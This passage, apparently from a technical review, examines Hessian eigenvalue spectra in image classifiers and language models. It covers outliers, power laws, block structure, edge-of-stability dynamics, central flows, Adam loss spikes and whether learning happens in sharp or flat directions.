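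In the same study, removing a ResNet-32's residual connections, the shortcuts that add a layer's input to its output, moved all the eigenvalues closer to zero. This was surprising because two-dimensional pictures of the loss landscape had suggested that shortcuts make it smoother.

### Spectra of language models

The cleanest evidence of outliers in a language model is the Pythia-160M spectrum that Granziol and Juarev used to test their step sizes. They measured it with full re-orthogonalisation on text from the Pile, the public dataset used to train the model. Using 30 times as much text did not meaningfully change the spectrum. A Pythia model with 1.4 billion weights also gave a consistent spectrum across step sizes.

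Much larger models seem to differ in having very large negative eigenvalues. In *HessFormer*, Granziol (2025) measured the Hessian spectrum of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that DeepSeek had trained to imitate one of its own larger models. Ten Lanczos steps on a quarter of WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, gave the nodes below. Multiplying each node's weight by 70 billion gives a rough estimate of how many eigenvalues it represents.

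| Node | Eigenvalues represented |
|---|---|
| −82,222 | 1.6 |
| −81,375 | 0.8 |
| −50,411 | 0.3 |
| −36,873 | 3.4 |
| −22,339 | 2.2 |
| −7,015 | 14 |
| 0.0145 | nearly all |
| 4,249 | 26 |
| 11,932 | 1.4 |
| 21,408 | 0.6 |

Based on this estimate, which comes from one random vector, only about 50 of the 70 billion eigenvalues lie far from zero. The two lowest nodes differ by 1% and may be copies of a single eigenvalue. The run also can't show that the other directions are exactly flat, because float32 rounding errors scale with the largest eigenvalue. Here that eigenvalue is 82,000, which makes the errors around 0.01, so a node at 0.0145 is indistinguishable from zero.

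Granziol calls the negative outliers strange because they mark directions in which the loss of a supposedly trained model could still fall steeply. But this loss is measured on WikiText and may not resemble the model's training loss, and a network can easily be at a minimum for one set of texts and at a saddle for another.

Small samples are another possible cause. Random variation between examples spreads the eigenvalues in both directions, as in the noise model of Baskerville and colleagues. Granziol's experiment with Pythia-12B bears on both explanations. The model's Hessian had negative eigenvalues on a small sample of the Pile but not on a larger one. On a different dataset, a larger sample shrank all the eigenvalues, but large negative ones remained. This suggests that noise caused the negative eigenvalues in the first case and unfamiliar text caused them in the second. But the second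 dataset may not have been so unfamiliar, because the plot captions call it Wikipedia, and the Pile includes English Wikipedia.

Granziol and Juarev also found very large negative eigenvalues in OpenAI's 120-billion-weight open model. They infer that the model had not memorised the test text, and suggest a possible connection with hallucination, the tendency of language models to state false things confidently. The measurement is too limited to support either claim. It used ten Lanczos steps and passages of only 64 tokens from WikiText-2. Such short passages give the model little context, which makes the next token harder to predict and so tends to enlarge R. Nobody outside OpenAI knows the training data. Granziol and Juarev call the plot "only indicative", and they lacked the resources to repeat the run with other sample sizes.

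Rounding may be a more basic problem. Their method moves the weights by ε times a vector of length one. With 120 billion weights, a typical entry of that vector is about 3 × 10⁻⁶, so their ε of 10⁻⁴ moves a typical weight by about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰. Float32 numbers near 0.02, a plausible size for a weight, are about 2 × 10⁻⁹ apart, so most weights of that size would not move at all. In Pythia-160M, ε = 10⁻⁵ moves a typical weight further, by about 8 × 10⁻¹⁰, and even then the outliers disappeared and the spectrum looked random. The 120-billion-weight result should therefore be repeated with larger steps. The 70-billion-weight run avoids this problem because it used exact Hessian-vector products.

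Li and colleagues avoided the problem of unfamiliar text by measuring the Hessian on training data. They trained a Llama model of about a billion weights to work when those weights are rounded to between one and four bits. Positive and negative eigenvalues were about equally common in the transformer layers, the repeated units that make up most of a language model. With 3-bit weights, the share of eigenvalues within 0.001 of zero rose from 7% to 41% over 80,000 steps. With 1-bit weights, it reached 63%.

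These shares are far below the 99.99% in image classifiers, but the negative curvature here is weak evidence about ordinary language-model training because this training method is unusual. Rounding turns the loss into a series of flat steps with no useful derivative, so training relies on an approximate gradient. The heavy rounding also prevents the model from fitting its data closely.

### Outliers or a power law?

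The division into bulk and outliers may itself be too simple. *On the Power-Law Hessian Spectrums in Deep Learning* (2022) proposes that the largest eigenvalues of a trained network follow a smooth curve:

λₖ = λ₁/kˢ

Here k is an eigenvalue's rank and s is close to 1. The formula fitted roughly the top 1,000 eigenvalues, apart from about ten outliers, but it failed for untrained networks. Goodness-of-fit tests on LeNet, a small image classifier, supported the formula.

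Suppose a network has a million weights, with λ₁ = 100 and s = 1. The top eigenvalues are 100, 50, 33 and 25. Only 100 eigenvalues are 1 or more, and 999,000 are below 0.1. An ordinary histogram would show a spike at zero and a few isolated values, like the spectra in earlier sections, even though the eigenvalues don't divide into a bulk and outliers. The largest-difference rule would give one outlier, because the largest difference is between 100 and 50.

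A spectrum can also follow a power law and still have outliers. In the 2022 work, the ten or so values that departed from the curve may be the class outliers, and the power law may describe the values below them.

Tang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Overlooked Hessian Structure*, extend the claim to language models and derive the power law by maximum entropy, which means choosing the least specific distribution that satisfies given constraints. Granziol also saw power-law-like decay in a 1.5-billion-weight language model on news text. But Granziol and Juarev point out that the models in Tang's study had fewer than a billion weights, and a fit to the top thousand eigenvalues is not direct evidence about the hundreds of millions below them.

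### What takes the place of classes?

The rough count of outliers for the 70-billion-weight model was 50, far fewer than one per class. A language model is formally a classifier whose classes are the tokens in its vocabulary, because it assigns a probability to every token at each position. The vocabulary has about 32,000 tokens in Llama 2 and 128,000 in many recent models, so one outlier per class would mean tens of thousands of outliers.

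Token frequency offers one explanation. The image datasets in earlier sections have classes of equal or similar size, but token frequencies follow a power law, as *Hyperbolic Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* notes, with a few very common tokens and many rare ones. In general, a class mean's contribution to its eigenvalue is its squared length times the class's share of the data. In the toy case from the previous section, each class made up a third of the data, so a class mean of squared length 9 contributed 9/3.

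Suppose instead that there are 50,000 tokens, that the k-th most common has frequency proportional to 1/k, and that the means are still perpendicular with squared length 9 and the bulk is still at 0.01. The most common token then makes up 8.8% of the text and adds 0.79 to its eigenvalue. The tenth most common adds 0.079, and the 80th adds less than the bulk eigenvalue. So this vocabulary would give about 80 noticeable eigenvalues, declining as 1/k, which is the power law with s = 1.

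This is only an illustration, and none of the language-model studies here tests it. Real token means are not perpendicular or equally long. A rare token may have a longer mean because the model predicts it badly, which would partly offset its rarity. Unequal frequencies also can't explain why power laws appear in image classifiers with balanced classes. And the outliers may not correspond to tokens at all. Arjevani's examples suggest that the number of outliers reflects how many distinct things a network must learn, which in a language model could be topics, grammatical patterns or types of context.

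Two of Granziol's observations fit an explanation based on the data. The Hessian of a trained 1.5-billion-weight model had outliers when computed on real news text but not on random text. More news text produced more outliers, as it would if larger samples contained more kinds of token. However, the software did not re-orthogonalise, and Granziol saw several ghost eigenvalues after 25 steps on a model of this size, so the outlier counts are unreliable.

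### Is a transformer's Hessian block-diagonal?

The eigenvalues alone don't show which weights interact, so researchers study this by dividing the weights into groups. Second derivatives with respect to two weights in the same group form the diagonal blocks of the Hessian, and those with respect to weights in different groups form the off-diagonal blocks. If the off-diagonal blocks are negligible, an optimiser can treat each group separately, which saves much memory and computation.

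In *Towards Quantifying the Hessian Structure of Neural Networks*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) explain why some off-diagonal blocks should be small when there are many classes. They study randomly initialised networks with at most one hidden layer, and define the blocks by grouping the weights into each hidden unit or output.

In the output layer, with cross-entropy loss, the Hessian block linking classes i and j contains the (i, j) entry of S = diag(p) − ppᵀ, where p is the vector of predicted class probabilities. If all C classes are equally likely, the diagonal entries are (1/C)(1 − 1/C) and the others are −1/C². The diagonal entries are therefore C − 1 times as large in magnitude, which is 9 times for ten classes and about 32,000 times for the Llama 2 vocabulary. The gap is smaller for hidden units. Two hidden units interact through the products of their output weights, summed over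 all C outputs. For a unit with itself, the products are squares, so the sum grows in proportion to C. For two different units, products with random signs mostly cancel, leaving a sum of order √C. The second sum is therefore about 1/√C of the first, or 0.6% for 32,000 classes.

An older explanation was that cross-entropy loss causes the block-diagonal structure, because its factor p(1 − p) vanishes as predictions become confident. Dong and colleagues point out that this factor appears in the diagonal blocks too, and that squared error gives the same structure when C is large. They present a large C as a sufficient cause but not the only one. In their small experiments, the blocks within each layer persisted throughout training. Under cross-entropy, the entries linking the two layers formed regular stripes at first, but these faded as training went on.

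A trained language model may behave differently from this theory. If it assigns probability ½ to each of two tokens, the relevant entries of S are ¼ and −¼, which are equal in size however large the vocabulary is. Many tiny off-diagonal blocks can also have a large combined effect. For example, when all tokens are equally likely, raising every logit by the same amount doesn't change the loss, but the diagonal of S alone would predict curvature in that direction.

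Granziol and Juarev tested larger blocks, each containing a whole transformer layer. They multiplied the Hessian by a random vector and kept the part of the result for one layer, then repeated the calculation with the vector set to zero outside that layer. If the layers did not interact, the two results would match. For a Qwen model with 0.6 billion weights and 28 layers, the relative error between them averaged 0.94, about as bad as predicting zero, and the cosine similarity was 0.31.

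If the contributions of the layers are unrelated, a cosine of 0.31 means that a layer's own block supplies about a tenth of the squared length of the result, and it implies an error of 0.95, close to the measured 0.94. The other 27 layers together supply the remaining nine tenths, or about a thirtieth each. Measured by squared length, a layer therefore interacts with itself about three times as strongly as with another layer on average.

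A second test, on a 1.3-billion-weight DeepSeek model fine-tuned on computer code, gave an error of 1.21 and a cosine of almost zero. Granziol and Juarev interpret this as strong coupling between layers, but numerical noise would produce a similar result. Two unrelated noise vectors of equal length would give an error of 1.41 and a cosine of zero, and the products in this test were more than 20 times smaller than in the Qwen test.

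Dong and colleagues' theory compares units or classes within a layer, while Granziol and Juarev's test measures interactions between layers in a deep network, so both can be right. But the Qwen result is evidence against calling the whole Hessian of a deep transformer nearly block-diagonal. The average squared error of a block-diagonal approximation on a random vector is proportional to the sum of the squares of the entries it omits, and smaller blocks omit more entries.

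Granziol's earlier test for sparsity doesn't settle whether Pythia-12B's Hessian is sparse. In one randomly chosen column, almost every entry was below 10⁻⁷, which Granziol takes as evidence that the matrix is sparse to within machine precision. But entries this small are compatible with large outliers and strong interactions. An eigenvalue of 1,000 whose eigenvector spreads evenly over 12 billion weights contributes only about 8 × 10⁻⁸ to each entry.

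Dong and colleagues review a 2024 study in which Zhang and colleagues computed the spectrum of each diagonal block of the Hessian and found that a transformer's blocks differ strongly from one another. Zhang and colleagues used this to explain why Adam trains transformers better than SGD does. SGD's single learning rate must be low enough for the sharpest block, so the weights in flatter blocks change slowly, whereas Adam can adjust each weight's step. In Li's Llama model, the embedding layer, which turns tokens into vectors, also differed from the transformer layers in that its eigenvalues were mostly non-negative.

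Blocks can differ in this way whether or not they interact, so the Qwen test doesn't refute the explanation. *What Does It Mean to Be a Transformer?* (Ormaniec, Dangel and Singh, 2025) derives the Hessian of a single transformer layer to address the same question. It attributes transformers' unusual properties to the attention block, which lets each token use information from other tokens.

An inaccurate block approximation can still be useful, because an optimiser can take good steps without an exact Hessian. Google used Shampoo, an optimiser with a block-diagonal preconditioner, to train Gemini 1.5 Flash.

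## How does the largest eigenvalue change during training?

Most of the spectra so far were snapshots, often from the end of training. Over a whole run, the sharpness tends to rise for a long time, often after a brief fall, and then hover around the highest value at which training is stable for the given learning rate. Researchers call the rise progressive sharpening and the hovering the edge of stability. Cohen and colleagues documented both in 2021 with full-batch gradient descent, which is rarely used to train networks but avoids the randomness of mini-batches.

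### Progressive sharpening

Their basic experiment trained a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 200 tanh units on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. It used squared error and a learning rate of 2/600, at which gradient descent is stable up to a sharpness of 600. The sharpness dipped briefly at the start, then rose until the network classified 99% of the training images correctly. It never reached 600, so instability did not affect this run.

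The team saw the same rise in sharpness in other small image classifiers and in a small transformer trained on Wikipedia text. Sharpness rose more in deep networks than in shallow ones, in narrow networks than in wide ones, and with larger datasets. It may hardly rise at all when a wide, shallow network is trained on an easy task, but it rose more than 300-fold in the VGG from the first section.

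The main exception comes late in training with cross-entropy loss, when the sharpness usually falls. As the network grows more confident, the factor p(1 − p) in the Gauss-Newton term shrinks, and the loss becomes less sensitive to the network's outputs. When Cohen and colleagues removed that factor, the largest eigenvalue of what remained kept rising to the end of training even while the sharpness fell, so the outputs were still becoming more sensitive to the weights.

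Why sharpness rises is an open question. *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (Cohen, Damian and colleagues, 2024) describes the rise as theoretically unexplained, takes it as given, and develops a theory of what happens next.

### The edge of stability

With a learning rate of 0.01, training the same tanh network is stable up to a sharpness of 200. Once the sharpness passed that value, the weights began to swing back and forth along the top eigenvector, and the swings grew, as the quadratic model predicts. At first they were too small to affect the loss noticeably, but after about 215 steps the loss spiked.

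The loss then fell again and kept falling over long stretches, with many short rises, while the sharpness stayed at or just above 200. The next few eigenvalues also rose and levelled off near 2/η. With momentum, the sharpness levelled off at the higher limit (2 + 2β)/η.

Cohen and colleagues also tested the quadratic model by switching, at several points in training, to gradient descent on the second-order approximation of the loss around the current weights. Before the sharpness reached 2/η, the approximate loss closely tracked the real one. After that, gradient descent on the approximation soon diverged, while the real loss kept decreasing unevenly. Training must therefore be kept stable by higher derivatives of the loss, which the quadratic approximation omits.

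Keeping training below the edge of stability is possible but slow. Training the VGG at a learning rate low enough to remain stable throughout would have taken at least 16,622 steps, compared with 329 at η = 0.16.

Another experiment shows that the learning rate was limiting the sharpness. The team trained at η = 2/200 until the sharpness had settled near 200, then cut the learning rate to 2/300 at step 6,000. The sharpness immediately began to rise, and it stopped only when it reached the new limit of 300.

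### Self-stabilisation

Damian, Nichani and Lee explained in 2023 how gradient descent avoids diverging. Cohen and colleagues give a short version of their argument. Let w̄ be a point on the valley floor, u the top eigenvector there, and s the current displacement along u. Expanding the gradient one order further than usual gives

∇L(w̄ + su) ≈ ∇L(w̄) + sλmax·u + ½s²∇λmax

The first term is the slope on the valley floor. The second changes sign with s, so it pushes the weights back across the valley and produces the swings. The third comes from the third derivatives of the loss and contains ∇λmax, the gradient of the sharpness, which points in the direction in weight space in which sharpness increases fastest. Because s is squared, this term has the same sign on both sides of the valley. Gradient descent subtracts the gradient, so each step also moves the weights towards lower sharpness,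 by an amount that grows with the square of the swing.

This produces a cycle:

1. Progressive sharpening raises λmax above 2/η.
2. The swings along u grow. If λmax is 1% above the limit, each step multiplies them by −1.02, so they double in size in about 35 steps.
3. Doubling the swings quadruples the third term, which soon outweighs progressive sharpening and brings λmax below 2/η.
4. The swings shrink, the third term fades, and sharpening resumes.

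The valley e^(−x)y² from the first section illustrates step 3. The sharpness on the valley floor is 2e^(−x), so its gradient points towards smaller x. For a displacement y, the third term is −e^(−x)y² in the x direction, which is exactly the slope of the loss in x. With η = 1.5, the limit on sharpness is 1.33. Gradient descent started where the sharpness was 2, and its swings increased x, which lowered the floor's sharpness to 1.37, then 0.49, then 0.32.

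The four-step cycle describes a single eigenvalue at the limit. Usually several eigenvalues reach it, and the weights then oscillate in several directions at once. These oscillations affect one another, and the detailed motion is often chaotic.

### Central flows

Cohen and colleagues avoid the chaos by describing only the smoothed path. Averaged over many swings, s is zero, so the second term of the expansion drops out. The average of s² is not zero. Writing it as σ², the smoothed weights follow

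dw/dt = −η[∇L + ½σ²∇λmax]

This is gradient descent in continuous time with an added penalty on sharpness, which nobody put into the objective. Its strength follows from the observation that λmax stays at 2/η. By the chain rule, λmax stops changing only if the two parts of the bracket have opposite effects on it, which requires

σ² = −2(∇λmaxᵀ∇L)/‖∇λmax‖²

Substituting this into the equation removes the component of ∇L along ∇λmax. The remaining component still lowers the loss, but to first order it does not change the sharpness.

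Gradient descent behaves like an algorithm that minimises the loss subject to λmax ≤ 2/η. Inside the permitted region, such an algorithm goes downhill. At the boundary, it removes the part of its step that points out of the region and moves along the boundary. If going downhill would lower the sharpness anyway, the constraint has no effect and the weights move back inside. Damian, Nichani and Lee proved a version of this result under certain conditions. The result describes the path the weights take, but doesn't guarantee that they reach the lowest loss in the region.

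Adding 0.01x to the valley's loss shows the balance, because the new term steadily pulls x towards smaller values, where the valley is sharper. At the limit for η = 1.5, the formula gives σ² = 0.015, so swings of about 0.12 push x up as hard as the added term pulls it down, and x stays constant on average. If the loss also depended on a third weight that had no effect on the valley's width, training would keep reducing the loss along that weight as usual.

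A central flow generalizes this equation to any number of eigenvalues at the limit. Cohen and colleagues tested it on several architectures, including a Vision Transformer trained on a subset of CIFAR-10 with η = 0.01. In the Vision Transformer run, one eigenvalue reached the limit of 200 at around step 2,900 and a second at around step 3,600. The central flow stayed close to the real weights throughout, while gradient flow, the path that infinitely small steps would take, moved far from them once the first eigenvalue reached the limit. The central flow also predicted the size of the swings in each direction, even though the individual swings looked erratic.

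The theory also separates two parts of the training loss:

average loss ≈ loss on the central flow + (total variance of the swings)/η

The training loss has two parts. One is the loss along the flow, which never rises, and the other is the extra loss from oscillating across the valley. The loss curve can therefore be jagged even when training is making steady progress. Raising the learning rate moves the weights faster along the flow, but it also lowers the permitted sharpness, which changes where the weights can go.

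The derivation is informal, and the evidence for it is that its predictions are accurate. They become less accurate at very large learning rates. Large spikes and higher-order terms also cause errors, more often with cross-entropy than with squared error. All the tests used full-batch training.

### Adaptive optimisers and weight decay

Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each step, multiplying it by 1 − ηγ, where γ is the decay strength. On a quadratic, the multiplier along an eigenvector becomes 1 − η(λ + γ). This stays above −1 only if λ is below 2/η − γ. Kalra and colleagues derive this limit and the corresponding one for Adam, assuming that Adam's scale factors change slowly:

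| Optimiser | Which sharpness matters | Stability limit |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent with weight decay | that of the Hessian | 2/η − γ |
| Adam with weight decay | that of the preconditioned Hessian | (2/η − γ)(1 + β₁)/(1 − β₁) |

Here β₁ is Adam's momentum coefficient. With the usual value of 0.9, the last factor is 19. This is much larger than the factor 1 + β for ordinary momentum because Adam averages past gradients, while ordinary momentum sums them, so a new gradient gets a weight of only 1 − β₁. Weight decay barely changes Adam's limit, lowering it from about 126,667 to 126,665 when η = 0.0003 and γ = 0.1.

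Adam's scale factors give training a second way to return to stability. Each factor is √v, where v is a running average of one weight's squared gradients. When the weights oscillate, the gradients grow, which raises v and shortens the steps. Cohen and colleagues isolated this effect in a simplified optimiser that has no momentum and uses one v for all weights. In a run on a sequence task, the top eigenvalues of the ordinary Hessian varied freely, while the rescaled sharpness settled at its limit. So the ordinary sharpness doesn't measure how close training with an adaptive optimiser is to instability.

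At that limit the effective step size, η/√v, averages 2/λmax, whatever η the user chose. This is the largest stable step for plain gradient descent at the same weights. In this regime η only changes how strongly the swings push towards flatter regions. A higher η strengthens this push, which often slows progress at first but later allows longer steps. In a test, a flow that used the same step sizes without the push optimised more slowly in the long run because it travelled through sharper regions.

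### Loss spikes in Adam

The running average v can also cause instability, because it responds slowly to changes in the gradient. *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam* (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) shows this on the loss ½θ², whose curvature is 1 everywhere. Gradient descent converges on this loss for any learning rate below 2. With learning rates far below 2, Adam first reduced the loss smoothly and then produced very large spikes.

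This happens because the gradient becomes far smaller than √v as θ approaches zero. New gradients then add almost nothing to v, so it decays by the factor β₂ at each step. With β₂ = 0.99, √v halves about every 138 steps, which doubles the effective step size η/√v. Since the Hessian is constant, the preconditioned sharpness also doubles.

Across different learning rates, the spike began when η/√v reached about 38, which is the limit the formula above predicts for β₁ = 0.9 and curvature 1. In one run the spike started at step 782. The gradient grew quickly but was still tiny compared with √v, so v kept decaying and the instability got worse. The loss started to fall again only at step 845, when the gradient had grown large enough to raise v.

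With β₂ = 0.9, the average responded sooner and the loss fluctuated only slightly. This fits the self-stabilisation account, in which stability depends on a fast response to the swings. With the commonly used β₂ = 0.999, the average responds more slowly, and √v takes nearly 1,400 steps to halve.

In a network with many weights, preconditioned sharpness can exceed the limit without causing a visible spike, because the update may lie mostly in other directions. Bai and colleagues report that a spike begins when the curvature along the gradient crosses the limit. They describe the same mechanism in fully connected networks, convolutional networks and transformers. Through this mechanism, a spike can occur even on a loss surface whose curvature never changes, though a surface that becomes sharper may also cause spikes.

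### Mini-batch training

Sharpness follows a less clear pattern in mini-batch training. When Cohen and colleagues trained their tanh network with SGD in 2021, large batches behaved like full-batch training. Smaller batches gave lower sharpness, which didn't always settle at a particular value. With batches of eight images and cross-entropy loss, sharpness fell during most of the run. The fall began when the network classified only 66% of the training images correctly, so the late-training effect of confident predictions probably doesn't explain it.

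Even so, SGD seems to reach its own edge of stability. The team trained the network with a batch size of 32 and a learning rate of 0.01, and regularly estimated how the next step would change the full training loss on average. Sometimes the step would have raised the loss, and sometimes lowered it. Doubling the learning rate or halving the batch size for the next step would have consistently raised the loss, while halving the learning rate or doubling the batch size would have consistently lowered it. The weights had therefore moved to a region where the settings in use were just about stable. The team tested only one network, but the pattern held with four other combinations of learning rate and batch size.

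The pattern is clearer in a language model trained with Adam on large batches. Kalra and colleagues trained a 100-million-weight transformer on web text, with about a million tokens per step. The learning rate rose during a warm-up phase, stayed constant, and then decayed. The rising learning rate pushed the preconditioned sharpness down. The sharpness then stayed at the stability limit during the constant phase and rose again as the learning rate fell. Critical sharpness, which measures how far the model can move along its current update before the loss rises, followed the same course but stayed somewhat below the limit.

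### Sharpness in OLMo-2 7B

Kalra and colleagues also measured critical sharpness in OLMo-2 7B, whose developers published copies of the weights from many points in training. The first stage, pre-training, covered four trillion tokens of web text. The second, mid-training, used 50 billion tokens from a mixture with more mathematics, academic papers and instructions. Critical sharpness fell rapidly early in pre-training, then rose through the rest of pre-training and through mid-training.

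Because the learning rate changed during training, the rise doesn't show what the curvature would have done under a constant one. After 2,000 steps of warm-up, the learning rate followed a cosine curve set to reach a tenth of its peak after five trillion tokens. Training stopped at four trillion, when the learning rate would have been about 19% of the peak, so the stability limit had risen a little more than fivefold. In mid-training the learning rate fell linearly to zero, and the limit rose without bound. Kalra and colleagues expected sharpness to climb for this reason. The curve could come from a model that stays near the rising limit or from one that is sharpening below it.

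The published checkpoints didn't include Adam's running averages, so the team rebuilt them by feeding each checkpoint 100 batches without changing its weights, then averaged critical sharpness over the next 100. Their batches held about 65,000 tokens, a sixtieth of the original batch size. The team acknowledges that the smaller batches change the stability limit but argues that the trend is still visible. They also measured the two stages on different data, so a difference in absolute sharpness between the stages would reflect changes in both the model and the text.

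Finally, critical sharpness depends on Adam's scale factors and the direction of the update as well as on the Hessian. The OLMo-2 curves show that the distance the model could move before its loss rose, measured in Adam's units, kept shrinking. This is good evidence of sharpening as it affects the optimiser, but it doesn't show that the largest eigenvalue of the ordinary Hessian rose.

### What happens when the learning rate drops?

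In these later experiments, lowering the learning rate raised sharpness. Ghorbani and colleagues had found the opposite in 2019, when they compared the spectrum of a ResNet-32 just before and just after its learning rate dropped at step 40,000. After the drop, the large eigenvalues were substantially smaller, and there were fewer eigenvalues at every size except very close to zero. The spectrum was stable over time both before and after the drop, so the change was not temporary, and they report the same result on VGG networks. They called it extremely surprising because they had expected a lower learning rate to let the weights settle into sharper regions.

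Part of the conflict comes from comparing different matrices. Ghorbani's team measured the ordinary Hessian, while the language-model results concern the preconditioned one. If gradients shrink after the learning rate falls, √v shrinks too, and the preconditioned sharpness can rise while the ordinary sharpness stays the same or falls. The quadratic example of Bai and colleagues is an extreme case. But the difference between matrices can't explain the result of cutting the learning rate from 2/200 to 2/300 in the 2021 experiment, which used plain gradient descent and the ordinary Hessian.

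The type of loss and the stage of training explain that case better. Image classifiers normally use cross-entropy, and a ResNet can classify CIFAR-10's training images almost perfectly. Lowering the learning rate late in such a run reduces the noise in the weights, so the training loss typically falls quickly and predictions become more confident. If the probability of the correct class goes from 0.9 to 0.99, the factor p(1 − p) falls from 0.09 to about 0.01, and the squared gradients of the outputs would have to grow ninefold to keep the curvature the same. The residual term also shrinks because the errors get smaller. Both effects pull eigenvalues towards zero across the whole spectrum, which is what Ghorbani and colleagues saw.

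Batch size probably helps explain this too. In full-batch training, the sharpness stays close to 2/η, so lowering the learning rate η raises the limit and lets the sharpness rise immediately. With small batches, the full-batch sharpness can stay far below 2/η, and sometimes it falls for most of the run, so raising the limit might not make it rise immediately. This might explain why the eigenvalues didn't grow, but not why they shrank.

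Batch normalisation is a less likely explanation. It makes the raw curvature depend on the size of the weights, so the spectrum would contract if the weights grew. But they would have to grow substantially right after the drop, when the steps had just become smaller. Batch normalisation can also make sharpness measurements misleading. In some of Cohen's runs with very small learning rates, the sharpness at the weights themselves levelled off below 2/η, but the sharpness between one step and the next reached it. By that second measure, these networks behaved like the others, so batch normalisation alone doesn't reverse the pattern.

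The most likely explanation is therefore that a lower learning rate allows more sharpness, while the network's growing confidence in its predictions reduces it under cross-entropy, and which effect is larger depends on the stage of training. One could test this directly by repeating the ResNet-32 learning-rate drop and also measuring the largest eigenvalue of the Gauss-Newton term without its p(1 − p) factor. If the explanation is right, that eigenvalue should keep rising while the Hessian's spectrum contracts. Most of the contraction should also disappear if the drop is repeated early in training or with squared error.

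### Do the sharpest directions stay the same?

The top eigenvector can change even while the largest eigenvalue stays steady. *Characterizing Optimizer-Dependent Training Dynamics Through Hessian Eigenvector Displacement and Localization* (Marjankowska, Modugno and Barucca, 2026) tracked the top three eigenvectors in small fully connected networks trained on MNIST and FashionMNIST. It compared SGD, Adam and SAM, a variant of SGD that looks for weights whose neighbours also have low loss. Training used batches of 128 for 100,000 steps, and the eigenvectors were recomputed on the full dataset about every 100 steps.

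The top eigenvector turned quickly early in training under all three optimisers (SGD, Adam and SAM), then more slowly. It always stayed somewhat similar to its earlier direction under SGD, whereas under Adam it ended up almost as different from its earlier direction as the top eigenvectors of two separately initialised networks are from each other. The total change under SAM was between these two.

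The optimisers also differed in how many weights the top eigenvector involved. Marjankowska and colleagues measured this by summing the fourth powers of the eigenvector's entries. For a unit vector spread evenly over k weights, the sum is 1/k. Under Adam, the sum rose to about 0.1, as if the eigenvector involved only ten of the network's roughly 90,000 weights. Under SGD, it fell towards its minimum, so the eigenvector became more evenly spread.

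Some of the movement under Adam may just be eigenvectors changing places. When two eigenvalues are nearly equal, a small change in the weights can swap their order or mix their eigenvectors, even if the plane spanned by those eigenvectors doesn't move. On MNIST, the gaps between the top eigenvalues under Adam sometimes fell below 0.001, so such mixing is likely. Earlier studies found that the space spanned by all the top eigenvectors is fairly stable during training. Mixing is a less likely explanation for the eigenvectors' concentration on a few weights, which persisted while they mixed and appeared across the top fifteen.

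These differences did not hold in full-batch training, where researchers have studied self-stabilisation most closely. Central flows rely on the assumption that the top eigenvector turns slowly compared with the oscillations, which change direction at almost every step. Snapshots taken 100 steps apart are too infrequent to test this, but a direction that takes thousands of steps to drift away would turn slowly enough.

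## Does learning happen in the few sharp directions or the many flat ones?

The eigenvectors of the outliers span the dominant subspace, a handful of directions in which the loss curves steeply. All the other directions make up the bulk subspace. Later experiments suggest that learning depends on the bulk subspace, even after the gradient has come to lie almost entirely in the dominant one, as it soon does in many networks. From then on, training still needs the small part of each step that lies in the bulk subspace, but can proceed without the rest. This is evidence against an interpretation that the gradient's alignment had suggested, that a network with millions of weights learns by moving in about ten directions.

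### The tiny-subspace claim

Gur-Ari, Roberts and Dyer (2018), in *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace*, split the gradient g into g_top, its projection onto the top k eigenvectors of the Hessian, and a remainder in the bulk. They set k to the number of classes and tracked the share of the gradient's squared length in the top subspace:

f_top = ‖g_top‖² / ‖g‖²

They trained three image classifiers with mini-batches, but computed g and the Hessian on the whole training set. The share started small and soon rose to nearly 1. One of the networks had about 90,000 weights, so a random direction in it would have a share of about 0.0001.

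For a wider range of networks they used a cheaper measure, which needs only one Hessian-vector product:

overlap = gᵀHg / (‖g‖ ‖Hg‖)

If the bulk eigenvalues were exactly zero, the square of this overlap could not exceed f_top. The average overlaps for classifiers ranged from 0.86, with randomly labelled images, to 0.97, so f_top would be at least 0.74. This evidence is indirect, because a gradient along a single bulk eigenvector would also have an overlap of 1.

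The top subspace changed little after about the first hundred steps, while the space spanned by the next ten eigenvectors kept turning. Gur-Ari and colleagues argued that learning may take place in the tiny, slowly changing top subspace. To first order, a step of −ηg changes the loss by −η‖g‖², so if g_top makes up 95% of the squared length, stepping along g_top alone should give 95% of the decrease.

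They illustrated the idea with a linear classifier trained on two tight clusters of points. Its Hessian has two positive eigenvalues, and the gradient always lies in the subspace spanned by their eigenvectors, so all the learning happens there. But the other directions in this example have no slope, so there is nothing to learn in them. In general, a direction can have low curvature and still have a large slope. The loss −0.1y, for example, has no curvature, but it keeps falling as y increases.

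Ghorbani and colleagues reproduced the concentration in a ResNet-32 without batch normalisation, where almost all of the gradient's squared length lay in the span of the top ten eigenvectors. The concentration was much weaker with batch normalisation, which also shrinks the outliers. They then compared the gradient with the straight path from the current weights to the final ones. The two were almost perpendicular without batch normalisation and somewhat better aligned with it. This was already evidence against the tiny-subspace claim, because a gradient that contained most of the useful movement should point at least roughly towards the final weights. Ghorbani and colleagues concluded that the concentration slows training.

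### Removing one part of each step

The direct test is to delete one part of every step and see whether training continues. Song, Ahn and Yun (2024), in *Does SGD Really Happen in Tiny Subspaces?*, trained networks with ordinary SGD until the gradient had aligned with the dominant subspace. They then switched to one of two modified updates:

Dom-SGD: w ← w − ηPg

Bulk-SGD: w ← w − η(I − P)g

In this formula, g is the mini-batch gradient and P projects onto the top k eigenvectors, which they recomputed at every step. Their alignment measure is the square root of f_top, and they switched when its running average passed 0.95, which corresponds to an f_top of about 0.9. They trained a fully connected network on 5,000 MNIST digits, a convolutional network on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, and a small transformer on 1,000 sentences from film reviews.

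With Dom-SGD, the training loss stopped falling and eventually rose slowly. Bulk-SGD reduced the loss as well as ordinary SGD did, even though it discards most of each update. Song and colleagues found the same result for full-batch gradient descent at the edge of stability and for SAM. Training with momentum and with Adam also stalled when they kept only the dominant part of the update.

The networks were still far from fully trained at the switch, when the convolutional network classified 53% of its training images correctly and the transformer 69% of its sentences. But the test begins only after the gradient has aligned, so it doesn't show how much the network learns in the sharp directions before that. On the quadratic losses in the first section, nearly all of the early fall in the loss came from the sharp direction.

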